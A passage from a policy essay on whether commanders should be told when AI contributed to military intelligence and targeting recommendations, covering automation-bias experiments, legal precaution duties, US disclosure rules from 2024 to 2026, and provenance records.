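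Specialists generally welcome these promises but consider them incomplete. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, calls the 2024 agreement between the US and China "only the starting point". SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute, finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* discusses "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before an enemy fires it. AI helps predict the launch, and a false prediction could lead to an attack on another country's nuclear forces before any president had considered using a nuclear weapon.

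Speakers at the Federation's workshops worried more about AI outputs that support a rapid decision and that nobody can check than about those people can check without time pressure. The commander in the strait might have an hour to find a linguist, but a president facing a missile warning may have only minutes. A president who learned about the AI at that point would have almost no time to investigate it. The president and the warning officers would need to know beforehand which warnings depend on the same software and what mistakes it has made in exercises.

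## Whether knowing about the AI improves the decision

If someone had told the commander in the strait that software translated the radio message, the commander might have sent for the linguist. The commander might also have shrugged, or thrown out a perfectly good translation because a machine produced it. Disclosure improves decisions only if all four of these premises hold:

1. AI makes different mistakes from people, so it matters which of them did the work.
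2. A decision-maker who knows about the AI can ask better questions.
3. People who learn about the AI adjust sensibly, becoming more careful where its output is likely to be wrong and still using it where it is likely to be right.
4. The improvement is worth the time and attention that disclosure takes.

There are other reasons to disclose the AI's involvement. Commanders have legal duties, and a person who answers for an attack arguably has a right to know how the recommendation came about. But if one of the premises is false, disclosure could respect that right and still leave the decisions no better, or make them worse.

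### Different mistakes

Image recognition supports the first premise best. In 2017, MIT students made a plastic turtle that image-recognition software classified as a rifle, a mistake no human sentry would make. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* describes a hypothetical case in which software flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons its users could not have predicted. Someone then looks at the video and sees that there is no weapon. The check is quick and effective because the person doesn't share the software's weakness.

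The premise is less convincing for language models. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that AI errors now tend to be less like obvious failures and more like plausible falsehoods, which overconfident analysts also produce. People and models can also overlook the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 exercise in which US Army strategists in training had to propose a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the language model they were using mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator had noticed students leaving Taiwan out ever since it dropped out of the news. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer one might well have mentioned it. Still, a commander who learned that AI had helped with these proposals would have had no particular reason to check whether they had left out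 Taiwan.

So the AI's mistakes only sometimes differ from a person's, but the way to check them differs more consistently. If a linguist translated a message, the commander can ask the linguist how clear the recording was and whether another reading is possible, but if software translated it, somebody has to find a linguist first.

### Better questions, if someone asks them

Knowing about the AI lets decision-makers ask new questions, such as whether anyone compared the output with the original or tested the system on this dialect, though they may not ask them.

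Wilcox and Metcalf watched a team fail to read an AI's plan critically in a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The team had access to Donovan, a system from the company Scale AI that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged its use at first, and as soon as they permitted it, the team asked it for solutions. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw thirty minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Everyone on the team knew the plan had come from the AI. This is one remark in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but it shows that knowing about the AI doesn't guarantee a critical reading.

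In two older cases, crews knew they were using automated systems but misjudged how far to trust them. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* trusted theirs too little and shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Patriot missile crews trusted their system too much in 2003, when faults in its automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that established practice in those units favoured the automated settings.

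A note that AI recommended an attack could make it easier for a commander to approve. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a habit called moral buffering. People who followed a machine can share the blame for a bad outcome with the machine or with whoever authorised it, which may spare them some guilt.

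A defender of disclosure can reply that much depends on the wording. "Software translated this message and no linguist has heard it" suggests a specific question to ask, which "AI-assisted" does not. Training would help too. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they consult the AI, and to see models fail in training before they use them in operations. An officer who has seen units run out of fuel in an exercise because of an AI-written plan will probably ask about fuel the next time.

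### How people respond to an AI label

Researchers have tested the third premise more than the others. They look for automation bias and for the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the algorithm is more reliable. A good way to separate the effect of the label from the quality of the advice is to give people the same advice and vary only whether it supposedly came from AI or from a person. This is fairly close to the problem of hidden AI involvement, because a commander who doesn't know about the AI will normally assume that a person did the work.

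Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment that some later work builds on, using 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", whether that source had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

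People changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the source was well tested, but more often for the AI when the source was still in testing. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with some background, and 16 percent for those with the most. This pattern fits the theory that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, but changing one's answer less often isn't necessarily wiser, since half of the recommendations were right.

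People who had done best in the practice rounds changed their answers about 20 percent of the time in response to a well-tested AI and 16 percent of the time in response to one still in testing. Those who had done badly hardly distinguished between the two. This is discouraging for commanders, because one who can't read radar imagery or speak the language of an intercept is more like the people who did badly.

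Horowitz and Kahn collected their data in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and their subjects were civilians. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier civilians, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The table shows the share of rounds in which people changed their answer.

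| Source of the advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Neither group responded significantly differently to AI and human advice. But the cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. This couldn't have helped them in the experiment, because both kinds of source were wrong equally often, but it would be sensible if the descriptions were accurate.

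The cadets were also better at resisting bad advice. In the easier rounds, where people could verify the answer from the picture, the researchers estimate that a cadet would be persuaded by wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time and a civilian about 18 percent. This may be because West Point teaches its cadets about AI. But the civilians took part three years earlier, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from other differences between the groups.

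Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in about four rounds out of nine, so one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 that the study counts. The researchers also caution that their measure can't fully distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

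Stronger evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve a strike, using a replica of a real targeting system (abstract in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and more detailed information eliminated it. The researchers found no automation bias.

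This result could count for or against disclosure. If the AI's information was as reliable as the officers', the label alone made people reject sound recommendations. If AI is less reliable in real operations, extra hesitation before a strike that may kill many civilians is what disclosure is meant to achieve. Approval rates alone can't show which is true. They also can't show whether people decided better when more detail closed the gap, since detail could reassure people about a bad recommendation as well as a good one. According to the abstract, though, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, which is more encouraging.

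The finding is hard to reconcile with the reports from Gaza that officers approved Lavender's names in about 20 seconds each. Kahn and colleagues think these early reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. The same officer might also hesitate in an experiment but approve quickly in a war, when hundreds of names are waiting and superiors are asking for more. Shereshevsky stresses that the finding comes from a single study with clear limitations.

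In an Australian experiment, AI-style captions made no detectable difference to whether trainee officers shot when they should. Dobos and colleagues asked 81 trainees to act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol and showed each of them 12 short videos. In each video, a stranger approached carrying a weapon, a phone or a camera. Some videos had boxes and captions like those of image-recognition software, some right and some wrong, and the rest had none. The researchers suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The trainees' situation also differs from that of the commander in the strait, who receives a report rather than the footage.

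*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more senior officers about what would make them trust AI. The officers were at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, and most were between 36 and 55 years old. They rated their trust in an AI technology in nine scenarios of a large war, with features that varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans shared control, 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous, and 0.47 when civilian casualties were highest. One officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

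The survey shows which facts these officers care about, and the words "AI-assisted" give none of them. It can't show how officers would react to learning that AI was involved, because every scenario involved it. The scenarios also gave the number of civilians killed, which a real commander learns only afterwards, if at all.

The third premise therefore looks half right. The experiments give little evidence that an AI label makes soldiers defer to a machine, and the Israeli experiment suggests that the label can make them reject advice they would have accepted from a person. Soldiers responded more sensibly when they had other information, such as how well the source had been tested or what data the recommendation was based on. Nobody seems to have given commanders a finished report containing a line like the one the ship report needed and tested how they decide what to check.

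### Why staff may keep quiet

Disclosing AI use can also make people trust the person who discloses it less. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found this consistently in *The Transparency Dilemma*, which covered tasks from communications to analytics and art, with supervisors, subordinates and professors among those who disclosed. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The researchers' explanation is that people see work done with AI as less legitimate because they feel it departs from how such work ought to be done.

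Disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. Changing the wording of the disclosure, telling people about the AI beforehand and making disclosure compulsory did not prevent this. The loss was smaller but still present among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

An officer who expects to lose some of the commander's trust by admitting AI use has a reason to stay silent. Suppose the officer would lose twice as much trust if the AI use were hidden and later exposed. The officer then loses less trust on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. The factor of two is invented, but in a headquarters that rarely rechecks its reports, the chance of exposure is probably far below one half. Compulsory disclosure changes the officer's incentive only if people who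 break the rule are likely to face consequences.

A commander should trust an officer less for passing on a chatbot's answer without checking it. But an officer who compared every sentence with the sources may unfairly lose just as much trust, and will then learn not to disclose next time. Disclosing what the officer verified might let the commander tell the two officers apart. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which examined how much detail news organisations should give about their use of AI, found that readers' desire for transparency can conflict with their trust in the news, but that not every disclosure creates this dilemma.

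None of these experiments was about military staff, who may react differently. Nobody using a Maven map chose to use AI, so there is no obvious person to distrust for it. American military leaders also want an "AI-first" force, so an officer may get credit for using AI and be tempted to exaggerate its role. Lushenko points out that leaders set the norms for how their subordinates adopt AI. Thanking an officer for admitting that nobody checked a translation may get a commander more such admissions than a regulation would.

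### The cost in time and attention

Writing a disclosure takes little time per report. If each one takes two minutes to write and ten seconds to read, a headquarters that handles 100 reports a day spends about three hours and twenty minutes of staff time writing them, and a commander who reads every report spends about 17 minutes reading them. Acting on the disclosures takes much longer, because a single check can occupy a linguist or an imagery analyst for an hour. The value of disclosure therefore depends on whether it leads people to the right checks.

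Suppose staff have time to check 10 of the 100 reports, and a check always finds an error if there is one. In 20 reports, the main finding came from AI and nobody verified it. Another 70 used AI only in harmless ways, such as formatting, and the remaining 10 didn't use it at all. The table shows how many errors staff would find on average if they picked at random from the labeled reports, or from all 100 if there were no labels.

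| Label | Unverified AI findings wrong 10% of the time, other reports 2% | Unverified AI findings wrong 2% of the time, other reports 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| "AI-assisted" on all 90 reports that involve AI | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| "Unverified AI finding" on 20 reports | 1.00 | 0.20 |

If unverified AI findings are the less reliable ones, a specific label lets the same ten checks find almost three times as many errors. A general label on 90 reports hardly helps, because it barely narrows the search. General labels could realistically become this common, since many of NGA's Luno contracts already involve AI. People who see the same label on nearly every page will probably also stop reading it, and may then miss the rare case in which it matters.

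Even the specific label has a side effect. On average, the 100 reports contain 3.6 errors. The ten checks find one of them, and 1.6 of the remaining 2.6 are in reports without the label. If the commander takes the absence of a label to mean that a report is sound, those errors become more dangerous than before, because the commander puts undeserved trust in an old database entry or a tired analyst's guess. The same goes for a report whose author used a chatbot without disclosing it, which looks even more trustworthy among honestly labelled ones. The experiments above weren't designed to measure this effect, so its size is unknown. It would help if every report, including those written without AI, stated who verified its main finding.

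These figures count all errors equally. Preventing one error that would send armed personnel onto a Chinese ship may justify hundreds of wasted checks, while preventing a wrong date in a weekly summary justifies none. The fourth premise is therefore easiest to defend for reports that could lead to an attack, when there is time to check them, and hardest to defend for routine reports.

### Is accuracy more important than origin?

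When AI findings are more reliable than the rest, the specific label does harm. It leads the staff to check the most reliable reports, so they find 0.2 errors instead of the 0.84 they would have found by picking at random. This is a good argument that commanders should care about how accurate a source is, not whether it is a machine. For example, nobody demands a warning that a computer worked out the ship's position instead of a navigator with a sextant.

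Wood's case for trusting well-tested opaque systems supports this view. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* adds that one can treat judgement as a finite resource. On that account, a commander who uses it worrying about software that formats reports has less left for the decision to attack. The West Point cadets behaved roughly as this view recommends, since they responded to testing and not to whether the adviser was a machine.

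This objection to the bare label "AI-assisted" seems right. If a commander could learn only one thing about a finding, its error rate under the present conditions would be more useful than the fact that AI produced it. But an error rate is specific to a system and a kind of material, so somebody has to know which system produced the finding to look up the rate. Accuracy figures also don't reveal false corroboration.

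Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a system succeed 99 times is less likely to check the hundredth case. Including a high test score in a report could therefore make decision-makers less likely to check it for errors.

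Even *Practical Judgment*, which defends opaque systems, requires users to know at least something about what a system does. One sentence could give the commander in the strait that knowledge: software translated the message, and the software does well on news broadcasts, but nobody has tested it on the local fishermen's dialect.

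## What law and policy require to be disclosed

No treaty or public American rule plainly requires anyone to give the commander in the strait that sentence. The law of armed conflict requires care in choosing what to attack, but it doesn't mention AI. From October 2024 until June 2026 at the latest, American policy required a warning on intelligence analysis based "solely" on AI, but the missile-boat report was not based solely on AI.

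### Precautions and the reasonable commander

The central legal rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not civilian. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) notes that the rule is probably also part of customary law, which binds them anyway.

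Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A commander can feasibly have a radio message checked if a linguist is available and there is an hour to do it, but not if a missile is already in the air. The protocol's standard at sea is "all reasonable precautions", which is slightly less demanding, but having a linguist check the message would seem reasonable there too.

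Commanders also may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Lawyers test this proportionality judgement by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time.

This standard can protect a commander who was badly wrong. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had much of northern Norway burned because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army, but they mostly did not. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of this charge because the danger could have seemed real given the information he had.

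A court would probably excuse the commander in the strait for the same reason. But the standard covers information that was reasonably available, and the commander might have learned about the translation software by asking the staff one question. Twenty years ago, few commanders would have thought to ask whether a person had translated a message. A commander who has read about the Chinese ship has less of an excuse, and courts will probably become less willing to excuse ignorance of AI as its use becomes better known.

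### Whether competent staff are enough

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine Israel's reported use of AI decision-support systems since October 2023. They argue that tools armies describe as mere aids now help identify, select and nominate targets, and could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. In a related policy note, *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) criticises the assumption that errors in these tools hardly matter because human reviewers will correct them.

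Their main concerns are bias, system error and speed. These can weaken a review even when the reviewers know they are using AI, and hidden involvement makes the problem worse.

Dorsey also warns that AI may reduce proportionality to arithmetic. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs a more senior officer's approval. The Pentagon has dropped these values from its doctrine, but they show how hidden AI could affect who makes a decision. Suppose the cut-off is five and a model estimates five deaths where a careful analyst would have estimated six. The strike then isn't referred to the senior officer, who has no chance to question the estimate.

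The contrary view is that commanders have always relied on competent staff, and that the law doesn't expect them to verify everything themselves. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, uses this argument to defend the Israeli army. It says that the army uses AI early on, to gather intelligence about a target, that other people later corroborate the intelligence, and that legal advisers review both the facts and the lawfulness of the attack. Wolf reports a similar Israeli argument, that people verify these targets just as they would if no AI had been involved.

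This argument holds when the later checks are independent of the AI. If two human sources and fresh imagery confirm that a building is a weapons store, it matters little that software first suggested looking there. The argument fails if the corroborating report came from the same model, or if reviewers spend 20 seconds on each name, as +972's sources said they did with Lavender. In the strait, it holds for the footage, because an analyst looked at it, but not for the radio message, because nobody who handled the translation afterwards had heard the original.

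Wolf takes a position between the two by dividing the verification of a target into stages. An army first decides which class of people or objects it may lawfully attack, such as the members of an armed group. It chooses a method for sorting individuals into that class, and then the features to sort them by. It then classifies a particular person, whom it must still find and identify before an attack. Wolf argues that precautions are necessary at every stage, and that the system's operator cannot control some of them. For example, engineers could test which features cause civilians to be misclassified as fighters long before an officer sees any names.

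The commander needn't take all these precautions personally, but somebody must, and that person must know about the AI. The duty in Article 57 also falls on those who plan an attack, so a planner who knows that nobody has checked a translation can't simply leave the matter to the commander.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a military that deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use time pressure to excuse a failure to take precautions. It also argues that a military can't comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it doesn't sufficiently understand. Wood, who defends well-tested opaque systems, could accept the second point, since testing is one way to understand how a system behaves.

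The law therefore seems to require that someone who can check the AI's output, and delay the attack if necessary, knows that AI was used. It doesn't clearly require that person to be the commander.

### The American rule of 2024

The United States adopted a more explicit rule in October 2024. President Biden had signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on the use of AI in national security. The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited agencies from issuing "reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs" without sufficient warnings for readers to recognise that they were based solely on AI.

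This rule was unusual in addressing what readers know. Many of the framework's other duties, such as testing systems and training operators, could be met without telling a commander anything. But the rule was narrow in several ways besides the word "solely". It prohibited using AI "with the intent or purpose to" issue such reports unmarked, so an analyst who merely forgot the warning might not have broken it. It covered AI only as a component of national security systems, which could leave out a public chatbot on an ordinary computer, and it gave nobody a right to enforce it.

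The framework required agencies to notify employees, as far as the law allowed, when AI had informed an adverse employment decision about them, such as one on access to classified information. It had no equivalent requirement to tell commanders when an AI output was part of the reason they ordered an attack.

Elsewhere, the same framework set a better threshold. It classed a use of AI as "high-impact" if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, among other things. The chatbot's answer about the Chinese ship would easily meet that threshold. The framework's list of presumed high-impact uses also included using AI as the "sole means" of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis.

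Agencies had to assess the risks of high-impact AI, guard against overreliance and report an annual inventory of such uses to the president's national security adviser. Their chief AI officers could waive some of the safeguards for up to a year at a time. But none of these measures required a disclosure to the reader in the report itself. The framework used a better threshold for deciding when agencies had to manage risks than for deciding when readers had to be warned.

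### Testing the word "solely"

How large a role AI played in the ship report depends on which steps one counts. A chatbot produced the main finding and helped write it up, while an analyst asked the question and sent out the result.

| What "solely" applies to | Was the ship report based solely on AI? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying evidence | No, the chatbot used intercepts and earlier reporting | Hardly any report would ever need a warning |
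| All the work on the report | Unclear, since the analyst may have edited it | One human edit could remove the duty |
| The main finding | Yes, on the public account | Someone must decide which finding is the main one |

The first reading makes the rule nearly useless, because even a fully automatic report on a satellite image is based on the image, which isn't an AI output. The second is closer to ordinary usage, and a lawyer defending the analyst's command would probably choose it. The third best fits the rule's purpose, because readers most need a warning when no person has reached the main finding independently. The ship report needed a warning under the third reading, but the framework's wording doesn't settle which reading is correct.

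No interpretation of the disclosure requirement covers the missile boat case, because people did three of the seven steps. The order to attack could still depend entirely on a mistranslated joke.

The word also lets an agency easily avoid the warning by having somebody glance at the report before it goes out. The rule does some good if that person compares the finding with the evidence, but if they only correct a comma, readers lose the warning even though nobody has checked the finding.

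### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said his agency had begun to put AI-made products in a template labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that he suggested NGA was the first American intelligence agency to do this routinely. He said commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know that no human had touched such a product, so that they could assess it and perhaps ask more questions.

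According to Whitworth, the label contains a matrix that shows whether a machine did the "exploitation" of the image (extracting information from it) or the dissemination of the product. If software only sent out an analyst's finding, a commander can trust the finding as much as the analyst who made it, but if software also interpreted the image, the commander may want a person to look at it.

An agency spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software generates the label from information included in the product. This avoids several problems with asking people to disclose AI use, since they may forget what they did or hide it to protect their reputations. But the label can only reflect steps that the system has recorded. If an analyst asks a separate chatbot what an object is and types in the answer, the label will presumably attribute the finding to a human.

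NGA has not released the full text of the label or a picture of it. It is therefore unclear whether the matrix identifies the model, gives its error rate, or records whether a person checked its work. Whitworth spoke mainly of products that are "100 percent machine-generated", so it is also unclear whether a product that mixes human and machine work gets the template. If it doesn't, the label has the same gap as the word "solely".

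### What changed in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the 2024 framework, but officials wrote that framework to carry out section 4.2 of NSM-25, so "associated guidance" very likely refers to it.

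The rule on warnings was probably still formally in force when the ship report circulated, because Lillis and Cohen date the report to "this spring" and the new memorandum came only at the end of that season. But a department could have suspended the rule earlier without saying so in public, since in January 2025 Trump had revoked the Biden order that called for NSM-25 and told officials to review what agencies had done under it. It is also unknown whether anyone had told the analyst about the rule.

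Nothing in the public text of the new memorandum obliges anyone to tell readers about AI. Several provisions come close:

- National security agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That helps the officials who manage the contract, but doesn't require anyone to tell the officer at the screen.
- AI systems must be "controllable", which includes the ability to monitor their operation and correct them.
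- Intelligence and defence leaders must set up training on what AI can and cannot do.
- Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for the lawful use of AI.

The last of these holds commanders responsible for AI but doesn't require anyone to tell them where it was used.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The administration says in its accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". A one-line warning on reports written entirely by AI must have been a small part of that burden.

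*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, is more favourable. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who also worked on the experiments with partly hidden aircraft, finds more continuity than change, especially in holding the human chain of command accountable. That seems right about accountability, but policy on warnings to readers clearly changed, because the one explicit rule disappeared and the memorandum did not replace it.

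The new memorandum also ordered three further documents within 90 days, by 3 September 2026: an update of Directive 3000.09 (the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons), a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex. The directive is an unlikely place for a duty to warn readers of intelligence reports, because its 2023 version covers the design of weapon systems, which must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in their use. The governance policy would be a natural place, since it must include requirements for implementation and reporting. It is unclear whether that policy or the annex restores the duty.

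The Pentagon may also have changed its targeting doctrine. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the technology company SoftwareSeni, says Bloomberg reported in June that the department had approved a new edition in April without releasing it. According to the post, commanders now supervise AI-generated recommendations and can veto them, whereas they used to approve each engagement in advance. This account is second-hand and should carry little weight until the doctrine is public. Even if it is accurate, a commander would know that AI made the recommendation but might not know that another model had translated the message it was based on.

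Congress could require disclosure by statute. Nguyen wants legislators to write the memorandum's assurance and accountability mechanisms into the annual defence and intelligence bills. Those mechanisms don't include a warning to readers that AI was involved, so Congress would have to add one.

### Older rules on intelligence sources

American intelligence analysts had to describe their sources long before there were rules about AI. Congress required standards for their analysis after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, and the current versions of the two main directives date from 2015. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, to explain uncertainty, and to separate the underlying information from their own judgements. ICD 206 requires them to cite sources in the analysis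 they issue.

How these directives apply to AI depends on whether the AI is considered a source, a method, or a writing tool. If the chatbot's statement about the cargo was a source, the analyst should have cited it and described how credible it was. If the chatbot was a method for reading the manifest, the analyst should still have described its quality. The analyst could leave it out only if it was a writing tool, like a word processor. In the ship case, the analyst used the chatbot first as a method or source and then as a writing tool, so an honest account under either directive would have mentioned the first use.

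These duties cover more than the 2024 rule because they don't depend on the word "solely". A careful analyst who used a machine translation to learn what a speaker said would describe it even if people did everything else. The directives are also much older than NSM-25, so they are not guidance associated with it, though agencies may revise them when they align their policies with the new memorandum.

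The directives have two weaknesses. First, they were written for finished analysis by the intelligence agencies, and it isn't clear that they governed a report from an analyst at a special operations command. Second, they don't explicitly say that AI is a source or a method, which one sentence of official guidance could correct. Without that sentence, an analyst who thinks of a chatbot as a faster search engine will cite the documents it found and leave the chatbot out.

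### Allied and international rules

Other countries' rules deal much more with human judgement than with what the person exercising it must be told. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares the main wordings. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" under JSP 936, its 2024 defence rulebook on AI. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A commander could meet either standard, at least on paper, by carefully considering a report without being told about its AI content.

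Some of the accompanying principles come closer to requiring disclosure. Under British policy, the relevant people should appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and NATO's principles include traceability. Under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, states should train personnel who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits. Those personnel could well include commanders. But a commander trained in the limits of translation software may still not know that it translated a particular message.

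The other international commitments are mostly about weapons. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), governments have affirmed that weapon systems must operate within a responsible chain of human command, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The European Union's AI Act imposes disclosure duties, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The most specific proposal is a non-binding suggestion to units, published in The Cove. In the article's scenario, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide on a target recommendation that an ally's model has given a confidence score of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 of those seconds. Before the commander authorises anything, the operator would state aloud the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and a flag for the origin of its data. The commander would then acknowledge each by name.

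A separate flag would mark recommendations from models that were supplied by an ally or recently updated. It wouldn't stop a strike, but it would change what the unit has to document and review afterwards. Officers would learn that a model was new when they received its recommendation. The public record doesn't show that Maven's users get this notice.

A commander is much less likely to overlook information spoken aloud than a label in the corner of a page. But the four items are not quite the right ones. A score of 0.94 is useful only if about 94 percent of targets with that score turn out to be genuine, and a model's name helps only a commander who knows its record. The items also omit whether anyone has checked the target. The article covers this in its first question for the legal officer, which is whether the target is lawful on verification that is "independent of the AI". With seconds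 to spare, that question is probably more useful than the score.

### What a better label would contain

A yes-or-no label is easy to write correctly, but the threshold for using it is either too high or too low. In the invented headquarters, 90 of the 100 reports involved AI, and 20 had an unverified AI finding at their centre. If machines did all the work on five of those 20, a rule covering only reports produced "solely" by AI would mark those five and miss the other 15. A rule covering any use of AI would mark all 90. The framework's phrase "a principal basis", applied to findings that no person has verified, would mark the 20.

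A graded label would state the task the AI performed, the check a person made, and how much the recommendation depends on the result. The table compares it with the 2024 rule. The last row is a hypothetical fully automatic product like those NGA has described.

| Case | Warning under the 2024 rule? | Graded label |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Arguably | Chatbot identified cargo. No check against manifest. Boarding depends on this. |
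| Missile boat | No | Software translated message. No linguist has heard it. Attack depends on this. |
| Report that AI only formatted | No | AI formatted text. Author reread it. No finding depends on this. |
| Automatic image report | Yes | Software counted vehicles. Nobody has viewed image. Only source for count. |

No single person can fill in all of this, because each staff member knows only part of the work. The first two entries have to come from whoever did the work or from the system itself, and the third from whoever writes the recommendation. NGA's approach suits the first entry best, because software can reliably record its own task but can't detect whether an analyst examined the image or only clicked to confirm.

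The form should also let people answer "unknown". In the strait example, the intelligence officer may believe that a linguist did the translation, and if the form offered only "human" and "AI", the officer would be likely to guess. An officer would be embarrassed to send a commander the line "Translator unknown, attack depends on this", and would probably have a linguist check the translation first.

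## Records of origin that travel with a recommendation

An officer who doesn't know whether a linguist or a program translated a message could look it up if the program had recorded its own work. Such a record is part of the message's provenance, which covers where the information came from and every later change to it. If each tool writes its part of the record as it runs, disclosure doesn't depend on an author remembering or admitting that they used AI. NGA's automatic label works this way within one agency. But the recommendation in the strait passed through several units' tools, which would all have to write records that the others can read.

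### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* sets out a format for records of origin that could travel with a recommendation. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, published it in April 2013 as part of a family of documents called PROV. Its uses range from reproducing scientific results to keeping audit trails, according to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation.

A PROV record contains entities, activities and agents. Entities are objects or pieces of data, such as a recording or a report. Activities use entities and produce new ones, and agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible. Links connect them, so a reader can see which recording a translation came from and which program produced it. Slightly simplified, and with invented names and times, the record of the translation in the strait might look like this:

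```
entity(radio_message)
entity(english_text)
activity(translate, 09:10, 09:11)
agent(translator, [type=SoftwareAgent, version="2.3"])
used(translate, radio_message)
wasGeneratedBy(english_text, translate)
wasDerivedFrom(english_text, radio_message)
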